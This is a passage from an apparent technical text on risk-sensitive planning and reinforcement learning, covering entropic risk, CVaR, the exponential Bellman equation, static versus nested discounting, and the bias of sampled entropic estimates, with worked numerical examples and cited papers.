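In all of these applications, the expectation is over fixed data. Each example has probability 1/n for every θ, and training changes only its loss. In reinforcement learning, the expectation is over outcomes whose probabilities depend on the policy. The measurement 5 stays in the dataset whatever θ is, but an agent that switches from the risky action to the safe one never again faces a loss of 10. The gradient therefore has to account for changes in the probabilities, and data collected under an old policy may provide little information about a new one.

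Risk also means something different in the two settings. A classifier with a high entropic risk may fail on the same sensor or the same group of people every time, while an agent with a high entropic risk may, by chance, do well on one run and badly on the next. The difference is greatest when a is negative, which discounts the largest losses. This is sensible for a classifier when those losses may come from wrong labels, but an agent's losses are real, and discounting them makes it risk-seeking.

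## Planning over many steps

A shop that orders stock on ten days, with ten possible orders each day, can choose among ten billion sequences of orders. It has far more policies, because each order can depend on the stock at hand. Dynamic programming, which Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s, avoids comparing policies one by one. It finds the best action for every state on the last day, uses the resulting values to find the best actions on the day before, and continues back to the first day.

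This works only if the best action in a given state is the same regardless of what happened earlier or what else could have happened. Averages meet this condition because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means, but most risk measures don't meet it.

### How backward planning fails

A person with logarithmic utility switches from the safe action to the risky one as their wealth grows, so the best action on the last day depends on the reward collected so far, which is not part of the state.

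Under CVaR, the better choice at one step can depend on the other branches of the plan. As the example for Fair-Coin Independence showed, CVaR can rank a sure loss above a gamble, yet rank the gamble higher if a coin toss first decides whether the chosen option applies at all. Backward planning starts after the toss, so it picks the sure loss and misses the plan that CVaR ranks higher before the toss. A planner who commits to the gamble in advance will want to switch to the sure loss once the coin has landed and the choice applies.

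Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz describe a general fix that makes the accumulated reward part of the state. It works for any utility and, with an outer search over the advance payment, for any optimized certainty equivalent. But it takes a lot of computation. A shop with eleven possible stock levels can have hundreds of possible profit totals, and the planner needs a decision for every combination.

### The exponential Bellman equation

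The exponential needs no such repair, because the exponential of a sum is a product. Let Rₜ be the sum of the rewards from step t to the last step, H. Then

exp(βRₜ) = exp(βrₜ) × exp(βRₜ₊₁).

Let Wₜ(s) be the average of exp(βRₜ) starting from state s at step t, with W equal to 1 after the last step. Since a already stands for risk aversion, b will stand for the action. For a policy that takes action b in state s,

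Wₜ(s) = exp(βr(s, b)) Σ p(s′ | s, b) Wₜ₊₁(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′.

A planner with a negative β wants W to be as small as possible. Every factor that multiplies Wₜ₊₁(s′) is positive or zero, so making it smaller never makes Wₜ(s) larger, whatever happens in the other branches. Rewards already received multiply everything by the same positive factor and leave the ranking alone. The planner can therefore minimize one state at a time:

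Wₜ(s) = min over b of { exp(βr(s, b)) Σ p(s′ | s, b) Wₜ₊₁(s′) }.

For a positive β, the minimum becomes a maximum. Taking logarithms and dividing by β gives the same equation in units of reward:

Vₜ(s) = max over b of { r(s, b) + (1/β) log Σ p(s′ | s, b) exp(βVₜ₊₁(s′)) }.

This is the ordinary Bellman equation with the entropic value of the next state in place of its average value. Solving it takes the same order of computation, proportional to the number of actions, the number of steps and the square of the number of states. If the reward is random but independent of the next state, the reward's entropic value replaces r(s, b).

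The logarithmic form is less likely to underflow on a computer. At a = 0.1, a thousand safe actions give W = exp(−700), or about 10⁻³⁰⁴, which is close to the smallest number that standard floating-point arithmetic can represent. The corresponding V is 7,000.

For a small example, suppose that an agent first chooses between waiting and rushing. Waiting pays nothing and leads to a normal state. Rushing pays 4 and leads to the normal state with probability 0.8, but to trouble with probability 0.2. In the normal state the agent chooses between the safe and the risky action. In trouble it has no choice and loses 5. At a = 0.1, the calculation starts with the last step:

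| Step | Option | W | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | Normal state, safe action | exp(−0.7) = 0.497 | 7 |
| Last | Normal state, risky action | 0.603 | 5.06 |
| Last | Trouble | exp(0.5) = 1.649 | −5 |
| First | Wait | 0.497 | 7 |
| First | Rush | exp(−0.4) × (0.8 × 0.497 + 0.2 × 1.649) = 0.487 | 7.19 |

At a = 0.1, the best plan is to rush and then take the safe action. Its return is 11 with probability 0.8 and −1 with probability 0.2, and putting these numbers directly into the formula also gives 7.19. Rushing and then taking the risky action has the highest mean, 9.4, but is worth only 6.08 under the same formula.

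### From Howard and Matheson to Whittle

Howard and Matheson introduced this recursion in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*. They assumed shift-additivity, which they called the delta property. For problems of limited duration, they used the backward calculation above and allowed the process to change over time. For problems of unlimited duration, they gave a policy iteration procedure, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. They used it to find the stationary policy (one that uses the same rule at every step) with the highest certainty equivalent per step.

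A year later, *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria* (Jacobson, 1973) brought the idea to engineering, where the state is often a continuous quantity such as a position or a temperature. The standard model has linear dynamics, normally distributed noise and costs that grow with the square of the error and of the correction. If the controller minimizes the average cost, the best correction is the same as it would be without noise. Control theorists call this "certainty equivalence", which is unrelated to the certainty equivalent of a gamble. Jacobson put the total cost inside an exponential and found that the best controller is still linear but depends on the size of the noise. He also showed that the same controllers solve games without randomness, in which a second player picks the disturbances. The second player is an opponent if the controller is risk-averse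 and a partner if it is risk-seeking.

Starting in 1981, Peter Whittle extended the theory to controllers that have only noisy measurements of the state. He showed that a form of certainty equivalence still holds, in which the controller plans as if the unknown quantities took specific values. For a risk-averse controller, these are pessimistic values, chosen by weighing how much harm they would do against how unlikely they are.

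### Where the cost becomes infinite

A one-dimensional case shows both Jacobson's result and a hazard that comes with it. Let the state x be an error, which changes by

x′ = x + b + w,

where b is the correction and w is normal noise with mean zero and variance σ². Each step costs x² + b², and the controller minimizes the entropic risk of the total cost.

Suppose that the entropic risk of everything from the next step onward is P(x′)² plus a constant. At the final step, where only the error counts, P = 1. Writing y = x + b, the controller needs the average of exp(aP(y + w)²) over the noise. The density of w falls like exp(−w²/(2σ²)), so the average is finite only if 2aσ²P is below 1. Completing the square then gives an entropic risk of

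Py²/(1 − 2aσ²P) − (1/(2a)) log(1 − 2aσ²P).

Adding x² + b² and minimizing over b gives another quadratic in x, with the new coefficient

P_new = 1 + P/(1 + (1 − 2aσ²)P).

At a = 0 the variance drops out. Over a long horizon P settles at 1.62, and the best correction removes 62% of the error however noisy the system is. At a positive a the variance stays in the formula, as Jacobson found. Over a long horizon P then approaches

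½(1 + √(1 + 4/(1 − 2aσ²))),

and the controller removes a fraction P − 1 of the error. With σ = 1, the results are:

| Risk aversion a | P | Share of the error removed per step | Long-run entropic cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.62 | 62% | 1.62 |
| 0.1 | 1.72 | 72% | 2.12 |
| 0.2 | 1.88 | 88% | 3.50 |
| 0.24 | 1.97 | 97% | 6.14 |
| 0.25 | 2.00 | 100% | infinite |

The critical value is a = 1/(4σ²). Just above it, at a = 0.26, every policy has infinite total cost once three random shocks remain, so the objective can no longer be used to rank controllers. Whittle called this "neurotic breakdown".

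The threshold comes from the opponent in the dual problem. Shifting the noise by w incurs a penalty of w²/(2aσ²), while the damage grows like Pw², so once P exceeds 1/(2aσ²), a larger shift always leaves the opponent better off. A risk-seeking controller has no such threshold. As it becomes more risk-seeking, it corrects less and less of the error, as if the noise would correct the rest.

### Runs without an end

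If a process never stops, its total reward usually grows without limit, and planners compare rates of growth instead. The entropic value per step is

lim as n → ∞ of (1/(βn)) log E[exp(β × sum of the first n rewards)].

Mirza, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Time Analysis of Risk-Sensitive RL via Noisy Power Iteration*, set out the modern form of the theory, in terms of costs. For a fixed policy, translated into rewards, it uses the tilted transition matrix

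G(s, s′) = exp(βr(s)) p(s′ | s).

Each step of the exponential recursion multiplies by G, so n steps multiply by Gⁿ. If the process can get from every state to every other and does not move in a fixed cycle, then by the Perron–Frobenius theorem G has a positive eigenvalue λ that is larger in absolute value than all the others. The expectation then grows like λⁿ, so the entropic value per step is (1/β) log λ.

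The matching eigenvector h has only positive entries and satisfies

λh(s) = exp(βr(s)) Σ p(s′ | s) h(s′).

*A Policy Gradient Algorithm for the Risk-Sensitive Exponential Cost MDP* (2022) calls this the multiplicative Poisson equation and shows that h measures the relative value of the starting states. When β is negative, the planner finds the best policy by minimizing the right side over actions in each state. When the model is known, power iteration solves the equation. It starts with any positive numbers, then repeatedly applies the right side and rescales until the rescaling factor settles at λ.

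Unlike the average reward, the eigenvalue depends on how bad outcomes cluster. For example, suppose a machine earns 10 per step in a good state and loses 10 per step in a bad one. In every row of the next table, the machine spends a tenth of its time in the bad state, but the length of the bad spells differs from row to row.

| Chance of breaking down | Chance of recovering | Average reward | Value at a = 0.01 | Value at a = 0.1 |
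|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 8 | 7.81 | 5.06 |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 8 | 7.31 | −4.15 |
| 0.02 | 0.18 | 8 | 4.37 | −8.02 |

The first row is the risky action repeated independently. In the last row, a bad spell lasts 5.6 steps on average, and at a = 0.1 the machine is worth little more than one that is always broken. The duality, which Mirza and colleagues also state for this setting, explains this. Keeping the machine broken for another step reduces the reward by 20 and adds a penalty of only about 2 for the opponent, because the machine would have stayed broken with probability 0.82 anyway. Under the opponent's probabilities, the machine is broken 99.9% of the time.

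Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz point out that when a process can leave a state for good, its long-run entropic value can depend on the starting state even if its long-run average does not. Suppose that a process starts in a state that loses 10 per step, leaves it with probability 0.18 at each step, and then earns 7 per step forever. Its long-run average is 7, but at a = 0.1 its long-run entropic value per step is −8.02, because exp(−a × return) grows faster along the runs that remain stuck than their probability shrinks. Those runs become ever rarer as the number of steps grows, so few people would want them to determine the value. With a fixed a, the long-run criterion can be far more pessimistic than the same a suggests for a single gamble.

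### Time consistency

The planner who wanted to back out after the coin toss had a time-inconsistent objective. Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, call a measure time-consistent if today's value of a gamble equals today's value of what the gamble will be worth tomorrow. The mean has this property by the law of iterated expectations. The entropic value also has it at any fixed β, because the exponential in today's valuation cancels the logarithm in tomorrow's.

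Entropic values are almost the only time-consistent measures that depend only on the probabilities of the outcomes, never fall when outcomes improve, rise by exactly any sure amount added to every outcome, and count any chance of a loss as a risk. Any time-consistent measure that meets these conditions must be an entropic value with a fixed β, with the mean and the worst case included as limits. If the condition on sure amounts is dropped, then under some technical conditions every ordinary certainty equivalent is time-consistent, including the logarithmic one. Time consistency alone therefore doesn't make planning simple, because a logarithmic planner never regrets a plan but still has to keep track of wealth.

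The proof shows why the assumptions leave so little freedom. It starts with a coin toss that wins or loses a tiny amount. The measure determines how much compensation would offset the toss's risk, and some value of a gives the same amount. Under the assumptions, this amount is the same at every later time and every level of wealth. If it is added to each toss, a long walk made of such tosses is always worth exactly its current position. Kupper and Schachermayer then rebuild any bounded gamble, approximately, as such a walk with a rule for stopping. To rebuild the risky action at a = 0.1, the walk stops on reaching 10 or −10. It stops at −10 one time in ten only if it starts at 5.06, so the gamble has to be worth 5.06.

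Each way of applying CVaR over many steps has a drawback. Applying it once, to the whole return, is time-inconsistent. Applying it again at every step, to the value of what follows, is time-consistent, but the result depends on when uncertainty is resolved. For example, a loss of 10 with probability 0.05 has a CVaR of 2.5 at α = 0.2. If a coin toss first decides whether there is a 0.1 probability of that loss, the nested CVaR is 5, although the overall probability is still 0.05. Without discounting, the entropic value is the same whether it is applied once or at every step.

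### What dynamic programming can optimize

Kupper and Schachermayer's theorem is about values, but a planner only needs to choose the right actions. In *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) therefore ask which features of the return backward planning can optimize exactly in every finite, undiscounted problem. They give the planner the best possible information, the full probability distribution of the future return for every state and action, as in distributional reinforcement learning, where programs learn whole distributions instead of averages.

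Only the mean and the exponential utilities let a planner choose at each step without considering other branches or past rewards. The only exceptions are relabelings of these that leave every ranking unchanged. Because the planner ignores other branches, mixing two returns with the same third one must not reverse their order. This is the independence axiom, which together with continuity leads to expected utility. Because the planner also ignores past rewards, adding the same amount to both returns must not reverse their order either. Among continuous utilities, only the linear and exponential ones meet this condition. The result assumes that small changes in the distribution cause small changes in the measure. Quantiles such as value-at-risk can violate this assumption, but the independence axiom rules them out anyway.

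Evaluating a fixed policy is easier than finding the best one. A single backward pass can compute both the mean and the mean square of the return, which together give its exact variance. This method fails only when the planner has to choose actions by a combination of the two. For CVaR, even evaluation is usually approximate. If the program stores N values per distribution, the error bound in the 2023 paper grows with the square of the number of steps and shrinks in proportion to 1/N. In a test on a chain of 70 steps, the error also grew quadratically but stayed well below the bound.

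The result covers only methods that must be correct in every problem and whose policies depend only on the current state. Adding the accumulated reward to the state makes exact planning for CVaR possible again, with the drawback already mentioned. With discounting, the return no longer has the simple exponential recursion.

### Runs that are certain to end

Many tasks have no fixed length but end sooner or later, as when a robot reaches its goal or a gambler goes broke. Su, Petrik and Grand-Clément (2025) study the undiscounted total reward in such problems in *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*, assuming that the process eventually stops under every stationary policy. They allow both positive and negative rewards, whereas earlier work on exponential utility required all rewards to have the same sign. They prove that, if the optimal entropic value is finite, some deterministic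 stationary policy achieves it.

The condition is needed because an uncertain length is itself a risk. Suppose a task costs 1 per step and ends with probability 0.1 after each step. The average cost is 10. The entropic risk is 13.4 at a = 0.05, 30.3 at a = 0.1, and infinite from about a = 0.105, where 0.9 × exp(a) reaches 1. Similarly, in larger problems a stationary policy has a finite value only if the largest eigenvalue of the tilted transition matrix among the states in which the process is still running is below 1. With a discount factor of 0.9 instead of random stopping, the cost would be exactly 10 at every a, so the usual practice of treating discounting as a chance of stopping fails once risk matters.

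Su and colleagues adapt three standard algorithms. Value iteration repeats the exponential recursion until it converges. Policy iteration needs a first policy with a finite value, and they have no practical way to find one. Linear programming solves for the values of all states at once, but they leave open how sensitive it is to rounding errors in the exponentials.

The result extends to EVaR, which for a reward is the highest value over a > 0 of V_a − (1/a) log(1/α), where V_a is the entropic value. The planner can maximize over policies and a in either order, so the best EVaR policy is also the best entropic policy for the best a. Su and colleagues solve the entropic problem for a finite set of values of a and keep the best result, which they prove can come as close to the optimum as desired. But the planner has to keep the a chosen at the start, because EVaR is not time-consistent and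 recalculating halfway through can lead to a different a and a different policy.

In one example, a gambler starts with a random amount of capital, wins each bet with probability 0.68, and must stop on reaching 7 or going broke. The gambler can also quit at any time. The payoff is the final capital, or −1 for going broke. The best policy in this example is riskier at higher values of α. At α = 0.2, the gambler quits at once, although the odds are favorable. At α = 0.4, the gambler bets 1 at a time and quits when only 1 is left. A gambler who starts with 4 and follows this policy reaches 7 about 91% of the time and otherwise ends with 1. At α = 0.9, the gambler makes larger bets and accepts a chance of ruin.

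### Solving for every β at once

A planner may care about something other than the entropic value and still use it to generate good candidates. In the two-step example, raising a from zero produces three plans in turn:

| Plan | Best for a | Mean | Average of the worst 20% | Chance of a return of 10 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rush, then risky | below 0.044 | 9.4 | −3 | 28% |
| Rush, then safe | 0.044 to 0.111 | 8.6 | −1 | 20% |
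| Wait, then safe | above 0.111 | 7 | 7 | 100% |

Each of the last three columns ranks a different plan first. Someone who needs more than 10 should choose the middle one, which doesn't require picking a value for *a*.

In their 2025 planning paper, Marthe and colleagues call such a list the optimality front. They prove that it is finite, although one policy can be optimal on several separate ranges of β. In problems with randomly drawn rewards and probabilities, neighboring policies almost surely differ only in the action taken in one state at one step, as they do here.

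To find the front, the algorithm uses the fact that the entropic value changes gradually with β. If the best action beats the others by some margin, it must stay best over a range of β, with a known lower bound on the range's length. The algorithm starts at β = 0 and jumps ahead by this bound. The jumps shrink near a β where the best action switches, so the algorithm takes small fixed steps there until the action changes. In the reported test, it needed up to 15 times fewer evaluations than a uniform grid of the same accuracy. The number of switches can't be predicted in advance.

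The method was tested on the shop from the first section, with room for ten items and ten ordering decisions. The front contained 20 policies. The next table shows how many runs in a million have a profit at or below a given share of the highest achievable average profit. The "Chernoff policy" minimizes the exponential upper bound on the probability of such a profit instead of the probability itself.

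| Policy | 25% of the average | 33% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best on the front | 12.6 | 84 | 3,260 |
| Chernoff policy | 23.3 | 118 | 3,280 |
| Highest average profit | 111 | 424 | 5,730 |
| Nested threshold probability | 1,540 | 8,370 | 1,000,000 |
| True optimum, using profit so far | 0.6 | 8.2 | 785 |

At the lowest threshold, the policy with the highest average profit fails almost nine times as often as the best policy on the front. Evaluating each policy on the real goal also works better than relying on the Chernoff bound. The nested method, which applies the threshold again at every step, is worse than ignoring risk, and it always fails at the highest threshold.

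The last row shows how much is lost by ignoring the profit so far. The true optimum fails one-twentieth as often as the front at the lowest threshold and a quarter as often at the highest. The best order for a shop well above its target can differ from the best order for one just below it, and no policy on the front can distinguish the two cases. Marthe and colleagues report that the gap can almost disappear when rewards are rare and the task is to reach a goal, as in a grid world where an agent walks near a cliff.

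The gains for CVaR are smaller. The policy with the highest average profit earns an average of 31.45 in its worst 5% of runs and 34.68 in its worst 10%. The best policy on the front raises these figures to 32.54 and 35.56. Optimizing EVaR as a substitute for CVaR achieves most of this gain, with 32.28 and 35.46. The practical advantage of the front is that one calculation covers every threshold and every level of CVaR, while the other methods need a new one for each.

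## Discounting splits the objective in two

The exponential recursion for planning works because every step uses the same β. With discounting, this is no longer true. Let r be the reward at the current step and R the discounted return from the next step on, so that the whole return is r + γR. Then

exp(β(r + γR)) = exp(βr) × exp((βγ)R).

The exponential still splits into a product, but the factor for the future has the risk parameter βγ instead of β. One step later the parameter is βγ², and at step t it is βγ^t. With a = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, risk aversion falls to 0.035 after ten steps and to 0.0005 after fifty.

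A planner can handle discounting with either of two objectives. The static objective is the entropic value of the whole discounted return, with a risk parameter β that shrinks over time. The nested objective keeps β fixed at every step, but it is not the entropic value of the return. Some papers, including *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025), call these objectives "non-recursive" and "recursive". Without discounting, the two are the same.

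### The static objective

Let Vₜ(s) be the best static value from step t on, in that step's own units. It satisfies

Vₜ(s) = max over b of { r(s, b) + (1/(βγ^t)) log E[exp(βγ^(t+1) Vₜ₊₁(s′))] },

where b is the action and s′ the next state. This is an exact recursion, but the equation changes from step to step, and so can the best action.

Suppose an agent chooses between the safe and the risky action at every step, forever. The safe action is better when risk aversion is above 0.044. Starting from a = 0.1 with γ = 0.9, risk aversion drops below that level after eight steps. The best static policy is therefore to take the safe action eight times and the risky action from then on, even though the environment never changes.

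Jaquette proved in 1976 that in any finite problem, some optimal static policy settles into a fixed rule after finitely many steps. Thoppe, Naskar and colleagues point out in *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) that the number of steps depends on features of the problem that are usually unknown.

If the agent recalculated its plan at step eight with the risk parameter reset to 0.1, it would choose the safe action again, so the static objective is time-inconsistent. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz note that the optimal policy becomes stationary once the state includes the current discount γ^t. The agent must therefore track the time step, but not its past rewards.

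### The nested objective

The nested value U solves a single equation for all steps:

U(s) = max over b of { r(s, b) + γ (1/β) log E[exp(βU(s′))] }.

The difference appears when the risky action's reward arrives one step late. The static value is 4.91, which is the entropic value of 0.9X, or 0.9 times the value of X at a = 0.09. The nested value is 4.55, which is 0.9 times the value of X at a = 0.1. The safe action is worth 6.30 under both.

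Thoppe and colleagues trace this approach to a 1975 paper by Evan Porteus, who required the risk parameter to stay constant across stages. In the first form Thoppe and colleagues give, γ multiplies U inside the exponential. Jonnalagadda and colleagues show that this form is the same nested objective with βγ in place of β at every step, so the two forms differ only in how they measure risk aversion.

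The nested equation has exactly one bounded solution when rewards are bounded. To show this, we take any two guesses U₁ and U₂ that differ by at most d in every state and substitute each into the right side.

- Since U₁(s′) is at most U₂(s′) + d, and the entropic value is monotone and shift-additive, the entropic value of U₁(s′) is at most that of U₂(s′) plus d.
- Multiplying by γ and adding the same reward, the score of every action under U₁ is at most its score under U₂ plus γd. The same then holds for the best action's score.
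- Exchanging U₁ and U₂ gives the inequality in the other direction, so the two results differ by at most γd.

The right side is therefore a contraction, meaning that applying it to any two guesses shrinks the distance between them to at most γ times what it was. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, applying it repeatedly leads to the same solution from any starting guess. With γ = 0.9, the error falls below 1% of its initial size after 44 rounds.

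A policy that takes the maximizing action in each state achieves this solution, and no other policy can exceed it, because no other action at any step can raise the right side. Since the maximizing action depends only on the state, a stationary policy is optimal. The argument works for both signs of β. It fails for the static objective because each step has its own equation, so there is no common solution to converge to.

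For the agent that chooses at every step, the two objectives rank three simple policies differently:

| Policy | Average return | Static value | Nested value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 70.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| Always risky | 80.0 | 66.4 | 50.6 |
| Safe eight times, then always risky | 74.3 | 72.2 | 61.6 |

The two objectives disagree because, in the worst-case reading, only the nested one discounts the opponent's KL penalty. In the static objective, discounting shrinks the damage the opponent can do at distant steps but not the penalty, so the opponent eventually stops distorting the probabilities. In the nested objective, the damage and the penalty shrink together, so the opponent distorts step 100 as much as step 1.

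### Solving the static problem

In *Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, Hau, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2023) solve the static problem with a separate value function for each step. Over a finite horizon, they work backward through the static recursion to get a deterministic policy that depends only on the state and the step.

An infinite horizon has no last step from which to start. Their algorithm therefore picks a step T, computes the ordinary risk-neutral policy and its values, and uses them from T on. It then works backward from T to the first step with the correct risk parameters. The static value lost compared with the best policy is at most

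aγ^(2T) Δ²/8,

where Δ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward, divided by 1 − γ.

The bound follows from Hoeffding's lemma, which implies that with risk aversion a, the entropic value of a quantity with range Δ is within aΔ²/8 of its mean. Risk aversion at step T is only aγ^T, which contributes one factor of γ^T, and discounting the error back to the start contributes the other. If the agent instead followed an arbitrary policy after T, the loss would shrink only like γ^T.

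In the repeated example, Δ is 20/0.1 = 200. Guaranteeing a loss below 0.01 takes 52 steps with the risk-neutral tail and 94 with an arbitrary one. Only eight steps are actually needed, because the risk-neutral choice is optimal from then on.

As Thoppe and colleagues point out, the risk-neutral tail ignores whatever risk aversion remains at step T. The bound limits the harm, though, and T can be as large as the user likes. The practical drawback is having to store a different rule for each of the first T steps.

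### How far apart the two values are

For a fixed stationary policy, the nested value is at most the static value if the agent is risk-averse, and at least the static value if the agent is risk-seeking. Jonnalagadda and colleagues prove this using the fact that the entropic value never falls as β rises. For a risk-averse agent, the static recursion uses a smaller risk aversion at every later step, so its value is at least as high. Thoppe and colleagues derive the risk-averse case from Jensen's inequality, because x^γ is concave for positive x.

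Jonnalagadda and colleagues also bound the gap, which is at most

|β|γD²/(8(1 − γ²)),

where D is the difference between the highest and lowest nested value of any state. The gap vanishes if transitions are deterministic, and it shrinks in proportion to β as β goes to zero. But D can be as large as the range of rewards divided by 1 − γ, and the bound then grows like 1/(1 − γ)³. For rewards between −10 and 10, with a = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, it comes to about 2,370, although every possible return lies between −100 and 100. It is informative only for small a, or when all states have similar values.

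The inequality makes the nested objective useful even to someone who cares about the static one. Among stationary policies, the nested optimum has the highest guaranteed minimum for its static value, but it may not have the highest static value. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz retell an example by Jaquette that shows this. At every second step, an agent picks one of two gambles. The bold one pays nothing now and 8 at the next step with probability 0.5. The cautious one pays 1 now and 8 at the next step with probability 0.1. With γ = 0.5 and a = 1, the nested optimum is to take the cautious gamble every time, which has a nested value of 1.40 and a static value of 1.53. Taking the cautious gamble once and the bold one ever after has a static value of 1.64.

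Thoppe and colleagues construct a similar problem to show that the mismatch can persist as γ approaches 1. One action gives a reward of 0, then 0 or 4 with equal probability. The other gives 0.5, then 4 with probability 0.25. At a = 1 the nested optimum is the second action for every γ, but the first has a higher static value when γ is close to 1. They describe the nested policy as arbitrarily worse because the ratio of the two expected exponentials goes to zero. The difference is less dramatic when measured in reward, since both static values grow in proportion to 1/(1 − γ) and the nested policy's shortfall approaches about 14%.

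The shortfall persists because, when γ is near 1, much of the discounted reward comes from steps where static risk aversion has already faded. For a gamble repeated at every step, the static value times 1 − γ approaches the average of the gamble's entropic values over all risk aversions between 0 and a as γ approaches 1. The nested value times 1 − γ equals the gamble's entropic value at a for every γ.

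In one class of problems, the gap between the two objectives' best values shrinks as γ approaches 1. If rewards are never negative and every stationary policy eventually reaches a state where rewards stop, Thoppe and colleagues prove that the best values among stationary policies differ by at most K(1 − γ), where K is a bound on the expected number of steps before the rewards stop. However, these values are expectations of exp(−a × return), not amounts of reward. For a sure return of 70 at a = 0.1, the expectation is 0.0009, so even a difference of 0.01 could correspond to a large difference in reward.

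### The case for each

The static objective is the certainty equivalent of the return, so the Chernoff bound, the robustness guarantee and the interpretation as required cash all apply to the return itself. Nested values can't be interpreted as certainty equivalents of the return, because they depend on when the agent learns the outcome as well as on what it receives.

Suppose the risky action's reward arrives after two steps. Its static value is 4.70. Its nested value is 4.42 if the agent learns the outcome after one step, and 4.10 if it learns the outcome only on receiving the reward. The distribution of returns is the same in both cases. There is no obvious reason for a program to give up reward for early news that it cannot act on, though some people prefer early news, and Kreps and Porteus developed a theory of recursive preferences in 1978 that allows for this.

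Hau and colleagues compared the resulting policies on five standard problems, simulating 100,000 runs of 100 steps for each. They scored every policy by the static EVaR of its return at a confidence level of 0.9 (a tail probability of 0.1), where higher is better. Two of the methods in the table search for the a that suits this goal, one with the fading risk parameter and one with a fixed one.

| Method | Machine replacement | Gambler's ruin | Inventory 1 | Inventory 2 | River swim |
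|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fading parameter, a searched | −6.73 | 5.34 | 67.4 | 189 | 303 |
| Fixed parameter, a searched | −10.00 | 4.17 | 64.6 | 188 | 217 |
| Static, a = 0.5 | −6.72 | 5.19 | 50.7 | 178 | 217 |
| Nested, a = 0.5 | −10.00 | 4.76 | 24.9 | 150 | 217 |
| Risk-neutral | −6.53 | 2.29 | 40.6 | 186 | 300 |

At a = 0.5, the nested policy does worse than the risk-neutral one in four of the five problems. But that value was arbitrary, and the same a produces more caution under the nested objective. The rows where a was chosen by search give a fairer comparison. In those rows, the fixed parameter worsens the score only slightly in the inventory problems but a lot in machine replacement and river swim. The score is a static measure, so the experiment shows how poorly nested planning does on a static objective, but not which objective is better.

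An example by Thoppe and colleagues shows the appeal of the nested objective. At each step, an agent can stay safe and earn nothing, or earn 1 and accept a 1% chance of falling into a state that loses 10 at every step forever. With γ = 0.9, a risk-neutral agent takes the risk. The nested value of taking it at a = 0.1 is −47.59, so the nested agent always stays safe. A static agent with the same a also stays safe at first, but after about 37 steps it starts taking the risk and continues until it falls. By then, discounting has reduced the present value of the permanent loss to about 2.

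Whether this is a mistake depends on why the planner discounts. If γ reflects an interest rate, a loss of 10 eight steps from now is equivalent to a loss of 4.3 today, so it makes sense to treat it as a smaller risk. But many people who train programs choose γ to keep sums finite or make learning more stable. They have no reason to want an agent that becomes less cautious over time, so a fixed risk parameter suits them better. It is also much easier to use, since it needs only one value function and one rule.

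### Discounting as a chance of stopping

Discounting is also commonly justified by the chance that the process will end. If the process continues after each step with probability γ, the average total reward equals the average discounted reward, so a risk-neutral planner can use either description. The two are not equivalent for a risk-averse planner, because discounting shrinks later rewards by a known amount, while random stopping leaves their size unchanged but makes it uncertain whether they arrive.

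For a process that might stop, the entropic value satisfies

U(s) = max over b of { r(s, b) + (1/β) log( 1 − γ + γE[exp(βU(s′))] ) }.

γ is now the probability that the process continues, and it appears inside the logarithm. If the risky action's reward arrives one step late and depends on the process continuing, its value at a = 0.1 is 4.42, compared with 4.91 under static discounting and 4.55 under nested discounting. The safe action's value falls from 6.30 to 6.03 because its reward is no longer certain.

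The difference grows over longer runs. An agent that always takes the safe action has a discounted return of 70 at every a. If each step instead has a 0.1 probability of ending the run, the average total is still 70, but its entropic value at a = 0.1 is only 24.1. One run in ten ends after a single reward of 7, and a risk-averse agent weights those runs heavily.

Anyone who discounts because runs end can therefore model the ending directly and omit the discount factor. The total reward then has an ordinary probability distribution, as in the static objective, and β stays the same at every step, as in the nested one. *Stationary Policies are Optimal in Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with EVaR* (2024) uses this approach, which keeps stationary policies optimal as long as the optimal value is finite.

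## Learning values from sampled experience

The planning methods above need the probability of every outcome, but a learner has only a record of its actions, the rewards it received and the states that followed. When the objective is average reward, even one observed reward is useful because it is an unbiased estimate of that average. A single observation gives a biased estimate of the entropic objective, which takes a logarithm after averaging, because the logarithm of an average generally differs from the average of the logarithms.

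### The bias of a sampled estimate

Small samples bias an estimate of the entropic value, just as small batches bias its gradient. The risky action has a true value of 5.06 at a = 0.1, but its estimates average 8 from a single play, 5.71 from ten plays and 5.13 from a hundred. By Jensen's inequality, the estimate is too high on average for a risk-averse learner and too low for a risk-seeking one.

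In ten plays of the risky action, there is a 35% chance that the bad outcome never appears, and the learner then chooses the risky action over a sure 7. If the bad outcome appears at least once, the learner estimates the risky action's value at 5.06 or less and correctly chooses the sure 7.

As the number of plays n grows, the bias shrinks at about 6.8/n and the standard error shrinks more slowly, at about 11.7/√n. After a hundred plays, the standard error is 1.17 and the bias is 0.07. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes about 14,000 plays, compared with 3,600 for the ordinary mean. Bias is mainly a problem for methods that take the logarithm of each small batch and then average the results. A thousand batches of ten plays still average about 5.71, whereas pooling all 10,000 exponentials before taking the logarithm gives a result close to 5.06.

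A learner can therefore store exp(βV) instead of V and take logarithms only when it needs a value in units of reward. Every sample is unbiased, but the stored numbers can cover an enormous range. With rewards between −10 and 10 and γ = 0.9, returns lie between −100 and 100. At a = 0.1, exp(−aV) ranges from 0.000045 to 22,000, and at a = 1 it ranges from about 10⁻⁴³ to 10⁴³. Precision also varies with the value. At a = 0.1, an error of 0.0001 in the stored number changes the value by about 1 if the true value is 70, but by only 0.001 if it is 0.

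### Risk-sensitive Q-learning

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, learns without a model of the environment. It keeps a table whose entries Q(s, b) estimate the value of taking action b in state s and acting optimally afterward. After each step, the learner moves Q(s, b) a small distance toward r + γ max Q(s′, b′), where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the next action b′. This works because the target is correct on average.

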